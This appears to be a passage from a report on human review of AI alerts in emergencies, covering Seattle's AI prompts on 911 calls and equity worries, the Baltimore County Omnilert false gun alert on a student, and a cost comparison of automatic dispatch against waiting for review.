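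Accepting a wrong prompt is more dangerous in Seattle, where it can delay help, than in Copenhagen, where it would have sent a patient too much help. In 2022, before the live prompts began in Seattle, a 71-year-old woman waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance after a transfer to the nurse line. Her estate alleged in a lawsuit that she died without receiving care. AI played no known part in the transfer, but the case shows how much harm a mistaken one can do.

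Criticism grew in November 2026. In a 2019 memo, a city technology officer had warned the fire department that using AI on medical calls posed risks to equity and recommended ways to reduce them, including a plan to inform the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that these recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that the memo mentioned bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation is complete. The City of Seattle's *2026 Privacy and AI Impact Assessment Corti AI* (2026) is dated 31 August, but city staff complete such assessments by answering questions about risks, whereas an evaluation would have to measure how the prompts affect callers.

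The experiment with crisis calls gives some support to the worry about equity, because bias passed to people when the advice recommended an action. Prompts to transfer a call are advice of this kind, so if the software misunderstands some accents and wrongly prompts dispatchers to transfer those callers, dispatchers could do so. The department could test this by hiding the prompts on a random half of calls, as the Copenhagen researchers did, and comparing outcomes across groups of callers.

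### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, wrongly flagged a student with a bag of crisps as having a gun. The system, Omnilert, searches school camera images for weapons and sends possible matches to trained safety staff, who can either validate an alert and notify the police or cancel it. Other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, for information only. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

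| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a member of the police department review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The human reviewers quickly and correctly dismissed the alert, but the principal did not know it had been cancelled and reported the alert 11 minutes later. Police drew their guns on Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, and handcuffed him.

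Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. The Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people, ten of them in the police department, had received the notification. School officials said that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but the investigators could not verify this because nobody provided attendance records.

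The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias and concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. The report recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

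Four students sued Omnilert, the school system, the county and others on 17 November 2026 (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). They allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, that police handcuffed and searched all four, and that the officers had not seen the cancellation, according to the summary in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). They also allege that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That last allegation looks too broad, since a review procedure existed and the reviewers followed it. The inspector general's findings better support the narrower complaint that the procedure did not reliably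 reach everyone who could call the police.

It is uncertain whether the principal showed automation bias. Contrary evidence was on the principal's phone, and three other people had judged the alert false. But it is doubtful that this evidence was accessible in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, because the message on the phone was easy to overlook and nobody can confirm that the principal had been trained. The principal did not accept the alert without examining the image.

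The case shows that review protects people only if the reviewer's decision reaches those who act. The reviewers could cancel the alert inside Omnilert, but copies had already gone to people who could call the police themselves. By the time the principal's report reached the precinct, it described a suspicious person with a weapon. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also found that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

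Reviewers therefore need the authority and the means to stop an action that someone else has started. The district could, for example, require anyone who reports an Omnilert alert to check with the reviewers first, and give the reviewers a direct line to police dispatchers for withdrawing reports. In the military case described earlier, officials could still call off the operation. At Kenwood, the reviewers had decided before the police set out, but nobody passed on their decision.

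### When is it worth waiting for a person?

In an emergency, a slow review can do more harm than the mistake it is meant to prevent. In Copenhagen, the software raised its alert an average of 83 seconds into a call, and dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest about 20 seconds later. A second person reviewing each alert would have to finish within those 20 seconds to avoid slowing the response. That might be enough time to ask whether the patient is breathing normally, but not to listen to the call again. If several alerts were waiting, the 20 seconds could pass before anyone looked at a particular one.

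The trial's figures make it possible to compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a wrong dispatch. Suppose that Copenhagen sent a full response automatically after every alert instead of waiting for the dispatcher to agree. Based on the 654 calls in the main comparison, this would have three effects:

- Patients in the 600 arrests that dispatchers recognised would get a full response about 20 seconds sooner.
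- Patients in another 54 arrests, which dispatchers did not recognise, would also get one.
- Crews would make 1,519 unneeded full responses, or about three a day over the 16 months.

Let one unneeded response cost 1 unit. If M is the cost of failing to send a full response to an arrest, and t is the cost of a 20-second delay, automatic dispatch is better when:

54 × M + 600 × t > 1,519

If the 20-second delay made no difference (t = 0), automatic dispatch would be better only if one missed arrest were worse than 28 wasted responses (M > 28). If the delay is as bad as one wasted response (t = 1), M needs to be only a little over 17. If the delay is worse than about 2.5 wasted responses, automatic dispatch is better even without counting the missed arrests.

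The calculation probably makes automatic dispatch look better than it is. Many people would accept 28 wasted journeys to reach one more person whose heart has stopped, and emergency ambulance dispatches would rise by only 2.7 percent. But patients in the 54 missed arrests may have received an ambulance anyway, just with a lower priority. Chest compressions would still have to wait until the dispatcher recognised the arrest and instructed the caller. And a wasted response should count as far more than 1 unit if it takes the only available physician away from another patient.

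The balance between delay and false alarms is different when an alert can send armed police. The Banner reports that fewer than 1 percent of Baltimore County's thousands of Omnilert alerts required staff to notify the police. If every alert had sent officers automatically, they would have made at least 99 unnecessary armed responses for each one that was needed, and could have shot someone during any of them. The reviewers at Kenwood needed no more than two minutes. That delay matters little on most days, but people could die because of it in a real shooting.

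An ambulance service can also send the vehicle immediately and let the dispatcher recall it. The patient loses no time, and a false alert wastes only a few minutes of the crew's driving. This works if the recall reaches the crew and a failed recall does little harm. A failed recall of armed police can be dangerous, so it is safer to finish the review before sending them.

The district could show each school gun alert only to the reviewers until they had decided. The principal would learn of a real gun up to two minutes later, and might have less time to lock the doors. On 20 October, however, the principal would never have received the alert and would have had nothing to report to the police.
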